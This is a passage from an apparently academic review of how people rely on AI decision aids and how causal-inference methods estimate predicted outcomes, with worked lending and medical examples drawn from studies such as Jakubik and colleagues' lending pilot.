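Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied a different kind of anchor, a first impression of the whole system. Students used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as using pineapple on no more than three days a week. The tool recognised some foods and actions well and others badly. Half of the participants began with rules it handled well, and the rest with rules it handled badly. Some in each half saw explanations, including the video segments behind an answer and the tool's confidence in what it had detected. The analysis covered 110 people.

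Participants who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to relying on the tool too much. Participants who saw the weaknesses first underestimated what it did well. Explanations didn't significantly change the number of mistakes or remove the effect of order. They made participants more confident about predicting the tool's answers, but participants predicted about 60% correctly with or without explanations. A run of good forecasts in the first month might likewise make a lender less careful in the second, even with the expected profit on screen.

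Neither experiment used a numerical forecast as the anchor. Rosbach and colleagues came closer by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. The AI's estimate influenced their final answer almost as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. But the experts' overall performance improved, and it is sensible to give two similarly good estimates similar weight, so some of this influence should not be counted as anchoring bias.

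### When following advice is reasonable

Collins makes this objection in detail against Rastogi and colleagues, whose participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had watched it perform at that level. They had no reason to expect the researchers to then reverse eight of its predictions. Collins argues that it is wrong to call people biased for using information the experimenters gave them, even if that information was deliberately misleading.

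The accuracy figures support his view. People working alone in the second experiment were right 61.9% of the time. If the AI's advice is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the person's, then when the two disagree on a typical case, the AI will be right about 78% of the time. Following the AI is then the better choice unless the person is unusually sure.

The formula that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring has the same problem. In a simplified version, a person multiplies the odds from their own evidence by the odds from the AI's advice raised to a power β. A β of 1 gives the advice its proper weight, and anything above 1 is anchoring. With β = 2, advice that should carry odds of 5.7 to 1 is given odds of about 32 to 1, as if the AI were 97% accurate. To show that β is above 1, a researcher has to know how accurate the person had reason to think the AI was,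 which can't be determined from how often people agree with wrong advice.

Collins also points out that every change in the second experiment that made people follow wrong advice less often made them follow correct advice less often too. The AI groups did better than people working alone when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out because the AI was about as accurate as a person. He thinks the usual problem is that people depart from good advice too often. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 studies, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, except on creative tasks.

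The objection is a strong argument against the label "bias", but the practical problem remains. A lender who turns away a good borrower because of a wrong forecast loses the same amount of money whether or not it was reasonable to trust the forecast. The objection does change the remedy. If people follow wrong advice because they believe the system is 85% accurate, they need better information about its accuracy, and training them to resist anchors could make their decisions worse.

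The objection is also weaker against the study of predicted outcomes. Jakubik and colleagues gave participants three practice loans, one with a wrong recommendation, and told them the right decision afterwards. Participants therefore had some warning that the system could be wrong, although three loans are too few to learn its error rate, which was also one in three in the main task.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

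In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of over-reliance that takes Collins's point into account. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, instead of with someone who rejects every wrong recommendation. They look at how often a person follows the advice when it differs from the person's own first judgement. They then split the shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

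Suppose a lender and a system initially disagree on 100 loan applications. In 60 of them, the lender knows nothing beyond the application, and the system is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, the lender has recent news about the applicant's employer that the system lacks, and the system is right only 30% of the time. The lender is right whenever the system is wrong.

Always following the system gives 48 + 12 = 60 correct decisions, and never following it gives 40. Guo and colleagues call the better of these, 60, the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is the 48 + 28 = 76 correct decisions made by an ideal lender, who follows the system in the 60 ordinary cases and overrides it in the 40 with news.

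| | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Best possible when following that many | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal lender | The 60 without news | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Lender E | 60, ignoring the news | 52 | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Lender F | The 60 without news, plus 20 others | 68 | 68 | 8 | 0 |
| Lender G | 80, ignoring the news | 56 | 68 | 8 | 12 |

The ideal lender still follows 12 of the 40 wrong recommendations, because nothing in those cases suggests the recommendation is wrong. That is 30% over-reliance by the simple count. A display that reduced this figure to zero would probably also make the lender reject a lot of correct advice.

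Suppose that adding predicted outcomes makes lender E behave like lender G. Lender E then follows 32 wrong recommendations instead of 24, so over-reliance rises from 60% to 80%. But correct decisions also rise, from 52 to 56, because the system is right in most of these disagreements and lender E was overriding it more or less at random. If the same display made the ideal lender behave like lender F, that lender would make eight fewer correct decisions. Whether extra compliance does harm therefore depends on how well the person was choosing when to comply.

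Guo and colleagues measure losses in the task's payoff, so mistakes on loans close to break-even add little to them. They divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. In the example, that gap is 16 correct decisions, and Lender F's reliance loss is half of it.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the advice on the wrong questions. In the hotel-review experiment, telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination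 loss than highlighting words did, with similar reliance losses. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise the cases where the AI is likely to fail. A predicted outcome helps with this only if its size indicates how reliable it is, as a figure close to break-even may do.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model reliance loss as the result of low trust in the AI, and discrimination loss as the result of failing to allow for shared evidence. They analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, correcting the low trust raised accuracy by another 2.6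 percentage points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

Low trust can also protect people from counting the same evidence twice. According to Kong and colleagues, a more capable AI can make a person who doesn't account for shared evidence less accurate once the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, exceeds 1 − β/2. Here β is the weight the person gives the AI, with 1 as full trust. The threshold is one half at full trust and about 86% at the weight of 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated. A display that raised trust without showing people which evidence they shared with the model could therefore remove this protection.

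Experts make the same two errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that people follow machines too readily. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a persuasive display may increase compliance without making people better at spotting bad advice.

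### Giving up a sure dollar

One set of experiments suggests that an AI prediction can influence people who receive no advice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted your choice. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take it alone and nothing otherwise. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

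The predictions in these experiments were about what people would choose, whereas a lending display predicts what a loan will earn. Naito and Shirado's participants also never saw the prediction before choosing. The results bear on how much authority people grant to an AI's predictions, which is closest to the idea that people read explanations as a sign of competence. They don't show how people would respond to a predicted outcome such as "lend: −$150".

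The four studies had 1,305 participants. In the first, 41% gave up the guaranteed dollar when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second, the figures were 45% with an AI, 42% with an AI they had chatted with first, and 15.3% under random selection. Across these two studies, the supposed AI prediction raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39. No AI made any predictions in these experiments, so the effect came entirely from what people believed.

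Naito and Shirado don't call giving up the dollar irrational in itself. People who treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted may expect to find $3 in Box B if they take it alone. But even by that reasoning, taking only Box B earns more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar didn't rate it significantly higher than those who took both boxes. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 on average and both boxes are worth $2.14. Some participants may have thought the AI was much more accurate, but the average estimate doesn't justify taking Box B alone.

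Predictions from human experts also have this effect. In the third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 10.6% of the time with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. Experience weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the last round, 30.6% of that group still took only Box B.

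## The view that the estimates must be sound first

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, are more concerned with whether a predicted outcome is true than with how people read it. "Lend: +$630" is a claim about what lending would cause. If a lender refuses the loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the system has to infer this from other applicants. That inference depends on why past lenders approved or refused them.

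The recommendation comes from the same estimates, so bad estimates do harm with or without a display. But the estimates don't have to be perfect. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 85% gets the right recommendation from any estimate above the 77% break-even point. Errors matter when they push an estimate across that point, and lenders' and hospitals' records can easily produce errors that large.

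### One recorded outcome per case

A potential outcome is what would happen in a particular case under a particular option, whether or not anyone chooses that option. A patient has one potential outcome with a treatment and another without it, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between the two. The hospital sees only the outcome of the option it chose.

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors treat 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The table applies these rates to 50 patients of each kind and uses a health score where higher is better. The scores in brackets are counterfactual.

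| Patients | Number | Score without treatment | Score with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untreated | 45 | 1 | (0.8) |
| Healthy, treated | 5 | (1) | 0.8 |
| Sick, untreated | 5 | 0 | (0.2) |
| Sick, treated | 45 | (0) | 0.2 |

Treatment raises the score of every sick patient, yet the recorded scores average 0.26 for treated patients and 0.9 for untreated ones. Treatment looks harmful only because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already ill. A display built on these averages would recommend against treating anyone, but the average would be 0.5 whether the hospital treated all 100 patients or none.

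Lending is simpler in one respect, because refusing a loan always earns the lender $0. But the lender doesn't know how refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the records contain outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision.

### How a system estimates the missing outcomes

The most direct method is to build a separate outcome model for each option. The model for option *t* uses only the past cases that received *t*, and learns how their outcomes varied with the recorded facts *x*:

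*m*ₜ(*x*) = average outcome of past cases with facts *x* that received option *t*.

In the example, the model for treatment learns 0.8 for healthy patients and 0.2 for sick ones, and the model for no treatment learns 1 and 0. The system then correctly recommends treating only the sick.

Real files contain so many facts that few past cases match exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. *Optimal Prescriptive Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru, 2019) describes an earlier system for diabetes care that used the most similar patients and recommended a new treatment only if the predicted improvement exceeded a threshold. *Optimal Policy Trees* (Amram, Dunn and Zhuo, 2020) notes that using a separate model for each option leaves each model less data to learn from. The models may also be most accurate for cases where the choice is already obvious.

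Reweighting uses the probability of the past decision instead of a model of outcomes. Let *e*ₜ(*x*) be the share of past cases with facts *x* that received option *t*. Each recorded outcome *Y* then counts 1/*e*ₜ(*x*) times, so that a patient who received an unusual treatment for their condition stands in for similar patients who didn't. The estimated average if all *n* cases received option *t* is

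(1/*n*) × the sum of *Y*/*e*ₜ(*x*) over the cases that received *t*.

In the example, healthy patients had a 10% chance of treatment, so the five who received it each count ten times and contribute 5 × 0.8 × 10 = 40. The 45 treated sick patients contribute 45 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 10. The total of 50, divided by 100 patients, gives the correct average of 0.5.

The method becomes unstable when the past decision was very unlikely. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives the example of an accepted loan application that had an 80% chance of refusal, which gets a weight of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With a 99% chance of refusal, the weight would be 100, and a single default could change the estimate considerably. Reweighting also gives averages for a group or a policy, so it doesn't by itself produce a figure for one applicant.

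The doubly robust method starts with the outcome model and uses reweighting to correct its errors. Amram and colleagues first estimate the probabilities *e*ₜ(*x*), then the outcomes *m*ₜ(*x*), and then combine them. For a past case that received option *t*, the combined estimate is

*m*ₜ(*x*) + (*Y* − *m*ₜ(*x*))/*e*ₜ(*x*).

For a case that received another option, it is simply *m*ₜ(*x*).

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a score of 0.5 for healthy patients who receive treatment. The five treated patients scored 0.8, which is 0.3 higher than predicted. Dividing 0.3 by their 10% chance of treatment gives a correction of 3 for each, or 15 in total. Spread over all 50 healthy patients, this adds 0.3 to the predicted average and brings it to the correct 0.8. If the outcome model is right but the probabilities are wrong, the model's errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias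 the estimate. The method therefore works if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are accurate.

The correction requires a recorded outcome, so it applies only to past cases. For a new patient, the system has to average the corrected estimates for similar past patients. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, consider the method hard to use in credit scoring because lenders cannot observe how refused applicants would have repaid.

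### Estimating and choosing in one model

Optimal prescriptive trees, which Bertsimas and colleagues introduced, estimate outcomes and choose an option in a single model. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the credit score is above 680. Within each leaf, the predicted outcome of an option is the average outcome of the past cases that received it. The tree recommends the option with the best total outcome for the leaf, using recorded outcomes for the cases that received the option and the average for the rest.

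When lower outcomes are better, as with blood sugar, training looks for the questions that minimise

*w* × (total outcome under the recommended options) + (1 − *w*) × (total squared prediction error).

With *w* = 1, trees are built only to give good recommendations. Bertsimas and colleagues found that these trees predicted outcomes poorly and gave optimistic estimates that new data didn't support. One likely reason is that some leaves have good averages by luck, and a search for the best-looking result favours them. In one simulated experiment, trees gave the best recommendations when *w* was between 0.5 and 0.8, which meant they were also built to predict accurately. Bertsimas and colleagues also typically require at least ten past cases of an option in a leaf before the tree may recommend it there.

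Jakubik and colleagues used prescriptive trees to produce the dollar figures in their lending study. They also used estimated outcomes to determine which answers counted as correct.

A short tree is easy to read, but its leaves may mix people whom doctors treated for different reasons. Jo and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding an irrelevant fact to the records of the 100 patients, such as whether they were born on an even or odd day. Suppose the tree can split the patients only once. If it splits them by whether they are sick, it correctly predicts an average score of 0.6 from treating only the sick ones. If it splits them by birthday, each leaf contains both sick and healthy patients, and the untreated ones average 0.9, so the tree predicts an average of 0.9 from treating nobody. The true average would be 0.5.

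With *w* = 1, the trained tree therefore uses the birthday question. Putting more weight on accurate prediction corrects this, but not in a variant that Jo and colleagues describe. In that variant, everyone born on an even day scores one point higher with or without treatment, so the birthday predicts scores well but is still irrelevant to the choice of treatment. The tree then uses the birthday question whatever the weight. It predicts an average of 1.4 but achieves 1.0, while the right question would achieve 1.1. Jo and colleagues propose replacing the leaf averages in the trees with outcome-model, reweighting or doubly robust estimates.

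### When past decision-makers knew more than the file

All these methods need two assumptions about past decisions. The first is that no unrecorded reason for a decision also affected the outcome, so that among people with the same recorded facts, those who received an option have the same potential outcomes, on average, as those who didn't. The second is that people with each set of facts had some chance of receiving each option, so *e*ₜ(*x*) is above zero. A randomised experiment satisfies both by design. Jo and colleagues note that nobody can check the first assumption in ordinary records.

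*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that when labels are selective, it is rarely reasonable to assume that the data include examples of each option for every kind of case. Cases that every expert would turn down never appear in the labelled data. If a bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 550, it has no repayment records for them. A model can still produce a dollar figure for such an applicant, but only by extrapolating from people with higher scores.

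Unrecorded reasons can cause large errors even with plenty of data. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files. Loan officers interview them but don't record the interviews. They grant 800 loans, of which 90% are repaid. Of the 200 refused applicants, 60% would have repaid, but the bank doesn't know this.

The outcome model learns a 90% chance of repayment from the 800 loans. Reweighting counts each of the 720 repaid loans 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, which gives 900 out of 1,000, or 90% again. The doubly robust method has no average error to correct, so it also gives 90%. With the payoffs from the earlier loan example, the display shows +$1,020 for every applicant, although a loan to one who interviewed badly is actually worth −$1,320.

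If the bank dropped the interviews and followed the display, it would lend to all 1,000 applicants and earn $552,000, less than the $816,000 the officers earned without the display. More data of the same kind would only narrow the uncertainty around the 90% estimate. Testing the model on other approved loans would also confirm the estimate, because those borrowers passed an interview too. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that tests on accepted applicants overstate how well a credit model will perform on everyone who applies.

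An officer who keeps interviewing could avoid most of the damage. In this example, a bad interview is 3.5 times as common among applicants who would default as among those who would repay. An officer who knew this would lower the 90% estimate to 72% after a bad interview. The loan would then be worth −$384, and the officer would rightly refuse it. But an officer who raised the estimate after a good interview would be counting the interview twice, since the 90% already describes people who interviewed well.

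The bank could also learn about refused applicants by lending to some of them at random. If it lent to 20 of the 200, it would expect to lose $26,400, a tenth of the loss from lending to all of them. Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of this kind from a real lender. They used it to test reject inference, the practice of guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and adding the guesses to the training data. Even their improved version brought only modest gains. A better method of evaluating the model helped more, increasing estimated profit by about 8% when the lender used it to decide what share of applicants to accept.

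### Outcomes that stand in for what matters

Another way to estimate the missing outcomes is to look at whether rejected applicants repaid other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to compare approved and rejected applicants' defaults on products such as credit cards and car loans. Rejected applicants defaulted more often, but someone who misses a credit-card payment might still repay a mortgage.

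Such a stand-in is called a proxy outcome, and systems often use one even when nothing is missing. For example, a bank may want to know whether a loan will make money but have data only on defaults within the first five months. A model of those defaults counts a borrower who stops paying in the eighth month as a success. Even a complete record of who defaulted doesn't show when they did. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) predicts both whether a borrower will repay and how long the loan will last, because the lender's return depends on both.

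In medicine, predicting a proxy can make the worse option look better. If a display predicts days in hospital, a patient who dies on the second day counts as a short stay, so an option with more early deaths could have a better forecast than one from which patients recover slowly. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites research in which a poor choice of recorded outcome created racial disparities in access to health resources. A system that predicts spending on care instead of illness, for example, would underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

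*Ground(less) Truth* also discusses cases where people care about more than the outcome a model predicts, so the model omits some of their payoffs. A lender may want to keep a long-standing customer, and a patient may care more about walking again than about leaving hospital early. A display in dollars or days can be accurate and still leave out these concerns. Because predicted-outcome explanations use units that matter to the decision, users may have little reason to ask how the system measured the outcomes.

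### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default. The larger payments can then cause the applicant to default.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can harm people and still pass a standard test of accuracy. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from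 the patients who would benefit.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 30% without it. The centre used to treat everyone. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, for whom the model had already predicted worse survival, and 20 more of them die within six months as a result.

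A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model appears to have improved because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups' survival rates.

A rising AUC doesn't always indicate harm. If the centre had previously treated nobody, and radiotherapy helped patients with slow-growing tumours, treating them would also raise the AUC. The AUC can also fall because treatment works. If doctors give effective drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model will look worse at identifying who is at risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, in which a single yes-or-no fact divides the patients and doctors had previously treated either everyone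 or no one.

Calibration has a similar problem. After the policy change, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. A model that led to better treatment would also become miscalibrated, because more patients would survive than it predicted. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment makes no difference.

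A sound predicted-outcome display would have prevented the error in the radiotherapy example. It would show 50% survival with treatment and 30% without for a fast-growing tumour, and 70% either way for a slow-growing one. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment. This view supports predicted-outcome explanations in principle. But the centre treated everyone in the past, so it can't estimate the 30% figure from its own records. It would need a trial or data from hospitals that had left similar patients untreated.

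Acting on a forecast also affects what the system can learn later. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which an organisation publishes a model, people respond to it, and the organisation observes outcomes only for those whose scores are high enough. A lender will eventually see the default if it wrongly expects a profit, but if it wrongly expects a loss, it will refuse the loan and never see whether the applicant would have repaid, so retraining on new loans won't directly correct the mistake.

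*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients in that group. Their survival may worsen because they no longer receive ECMO. If ECMO then improves enough to help them, the hospital's records won't show it.

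The share of missing outcomes can be large among real patients. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. In many of these cases, doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery, and the patient died. If developers record all these deaths as failures to recover, the model largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

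For each patient, Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well sometimes gave quite different forecasts for the others. Training a model to match the experts more closely generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. These results show that a standard test can miss large disagreements about the patients for whom the decision is hardest. They don't establish which forecasts were right, since the experts were guessing too.

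van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without it. Hospitals can rarely run a new trial for every update, so Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use earlier trials to calculate a range for an updated model's effect. They assume that people trust a model more when it has a better record, which improves outcomes when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong. So far they have tested the method only in a simulation. It suits diagnosis, where doctors can often establish the right answer later, better than forecasts that change the outcome.

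### What a display can show about its own uncertainty

A designer might add a range to each predicted outcome, but the usual kind accounts only for chance variation in the data. In the interview example, a 95% confidence interval based on 800 loans runs from +$858 to +$1,182, but the true average for all 1,000 applicants is +$552. With 80,000 loans, the interval would be a tenth as wide and would still exclude the true average. A warning about sparse data wouldn't appear either, because there are hundreds of similar loans.

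Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate a different kind of range. They set a limit on how much more likely refused applicants are to default than approved ones with the same recorded facts, then find every result consistent with that limit. For the 1,000 applicants, the method gives these ranges for the average value of a loan.

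| Assumed default rate of refused applicants | Chance of repayment, all applicants | Expected result of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as approved applicants | 90% | +$1,020 |
| Up to twice as high | 88% to 90% | +$864 to +$1,020 |
| Up to four times as high | 84% to 90% | +$552 to +$1,020 |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 72% to 92% | −$384 to +$1,176 |

In the example, refused applicants are four times as likely to default, so a range that allows for only twice the rate is too narrow. With no limit, the range includes both a loss and a profit. Without further assumptions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range of possible results when past decision-makers saw information missing from the records. Someone has to choose the limit using knowledge from outside the data, such as how officers conduct interviews.

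Assumptions about unobserved outcomes can affect many decisions. Rambachan and colleagues analysed personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, comparing a standard risk score with one that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, the two scores would lead to different decisions on 10.1% of all applications. The comparison doesn't show which score is better, because the bank never learned how the unfunded applicants would have repaid.

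Rambachan and colleagues recommend that researchers report such ranges, but they didn't test whether loan officers make better decisions with them. The confidence labels in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment and the blurred icons in Finger and Bisantz's showed some promise, but neither study tested ranges for predicted outcomes or warnings about missing cases.

In the interview example, a note saying "This estimate comes from applicants who passed an interview" might help more than a range. An officer would then know that the +$1,020 doesn't apply to someone who has just interviewed badly. A range from −$384 to +$1,176 could also be useful if it made the officer rely on the interview instead. But a hurried officer might take the midpoint, +$396, as the real forecast and grant the loan.

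## Whether predicted outcomes lead people to follow wrong advice: the lending experiment

The most direct test of whether predicted outcomes increase over-reliance is a pilot study that Jakubik and colleagues presented at a workshop on explainable data mining in September 2022. They asked 121 people with no special training in lending to decide which loan applications to grant. The applications came from Lending Club, a US platform on which individuals lent money to one another.

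All participants saw six features of each application and a recommendation to lend or refuse. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw how much each feature counted toward the recommendation, and a third saw the predicted outcome of each option in dollars. After three practice loans, participants decided on 12 test loans. The recommendation was right for eight of these and wrong for four, so anyone who followed all the advice would have been right 66.7% of the time.

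| Recommendations followed | No explanation | Feature importance | Predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 62.0% | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| Recommendations on loans with a negative predicted outcome | 70.7% | 68.4% | 80.6% |

Participants who saw predicted outcomes followed about 2.8 of the four wrong recommendations on average, compared with about 2.5 in each of the other two groups, or roughly one extra mistake for every three people. The increase was slightly larger for loans with a negative forecast, as Jakubik and colleagues had expected from research on loss aversion. Feature importance made almost no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. Accuracy barely differed between the three groups.

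Jakubik and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and neither increase is statistically significant at the 5% level. For wrong recommendations, the comparison between predicted outcomes and no explanation gave p = 0.14, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the display had no effect. For negative forecasts, p was 0.08.

By a rough calculation, 121 people are too few to estimate the display's effect on over-reliance precisely. If the p-value of 0.14 comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the difference of 8.9 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +21. The display might therefore have slightly reduced over-reliance, or it might have raised it by about 20 percentage points. With groups of about 40 and this much variability, a study has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true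 effect of 8.9 points. An 80% chance would require about 145 people in each group.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

People who follow more wrong advice might be expected to make worse decisions, but the number of recommendations someone follows only sets limits on accuracy. With two options, if the AI has accuracy *a* and the person follows a share *r* of its recommendations, the person's accuracy must lie between

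|*a* + *r* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *r*|.

Suppose an AI is right about 20 of 30 loans, and a lender follows 27 of its recommendations. The lender then gets between 17 loans right (56.7%), if all three overrides reject good advice, and 23 (76.7%), if all three correct errors.

Jakubik and colleagues give a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, where *a* is 66.7% and *r* is 90%. The lower figure is probably the share of wrong decisions in the worst case, where 56.7% are correct, and the upper one looks like a misprint. Four of the pilot's five authors later published the correct bounds in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023).

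The error matters because the study's second hypothesis carries the expected rise in reliance over to the accuracy of decisions. The printed range has a midpoint of 60.5%, which is 6 points below the AI's own accuracy, so it seems to show that heavy reliance pulls accuracy down. The correct range gives no such impression. Whenever *r* is at least *a*, its midpoint is

[(*a* + *r* − 1) + (1 + *a* − *r*)] ÷ 2 = *a*.

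As reliance rises above the AI's accuracy, the best and worst possible results move towards that accuracy at the same rate.

| Recommendations followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Midpoint | Expected accuracy of someone who can't tell right advice from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 80% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
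| 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The last column uses a formula from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). A person who follows recommendations at random has an expected accuracy of

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*r*,

which increases with *r* if the AI is right more than half the time. The midpoint is therefore not a forecast of what people will achieve. With an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, someone who follows 90% of its advice at random can expect 63.3%, a third of the way up the possible range.

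More compliance also makes this person more accurate. Anyone who expects predicted outcomes to lower accuracy must therefore also assume that people who see them get worse at choosing which recommendations to override. The bounds don't support this assumption, because they show only that someone who follows nearly every recommendation can't be much more or much less accurate than the AI.

### The discrimination gap in the pilot

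The discrimination gap, the difference between the shares of right and wrong recommendations followed, measures this ability. In the pilot, with eight right recommendations and four wrong ones, it is tied to accuracy by

accuracy = (1 + *w* + 2*g*) ÷ 3,

where *w* is the share of wrong recommendations followed and *g* is the gap. If *g* stays the same, people who follow more wrong advice must also be following more right advice, and accuracy rises because there was twice as much right advice.

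| | No explanation | Feature importance | Predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a gap of zero | 54.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Gap needed to match the AI's accuracy | 19.0 points | 18.8 points | 14.6 points |
| Largest possible gap | 38.0 points | 37.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Gap relative to no explanation, if accuracy was equal | – | 0.3 points smaller | 4.5 points smaller |

The bottom row is closest to the study's result, since accuracy barely differed. Participants who saw predicted outcomes followed 8.9 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations than those who saw no explanation. For accuracy to be equal, they must also have followed about 4.5 points more of the right ones, so the gap between how often they followed right and wrong recommendations was about 4.5 points smaller. Following more recommendations would by itself have raised their accuracy by about 3 points,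 but they were worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which cancelled the gain.

This agrees with Jakubik and colleagues' conclusion that predicted outcomes made it harder for people to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. But the estimate of the gap is at least as uncertain as the figures used to calculate it. Each extra percentage point of accuracy in the predicted-outcome group would make the narrowing of the gap 1.5 points smaller, so a 3-point advantage would remove it.

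A smaller gap doesn't always mean poorer judgement, either. Someone who becomes more willing to follow any advice will eventually follow nearly all of it, right and wrong, and the gap will shrink towards zero. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates willingness from ability. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used it to compare several designs for AI assistance. Applied to advice, with *H* as the share of right recommendations followed and *F* as the share of wrong ones, the two measures are

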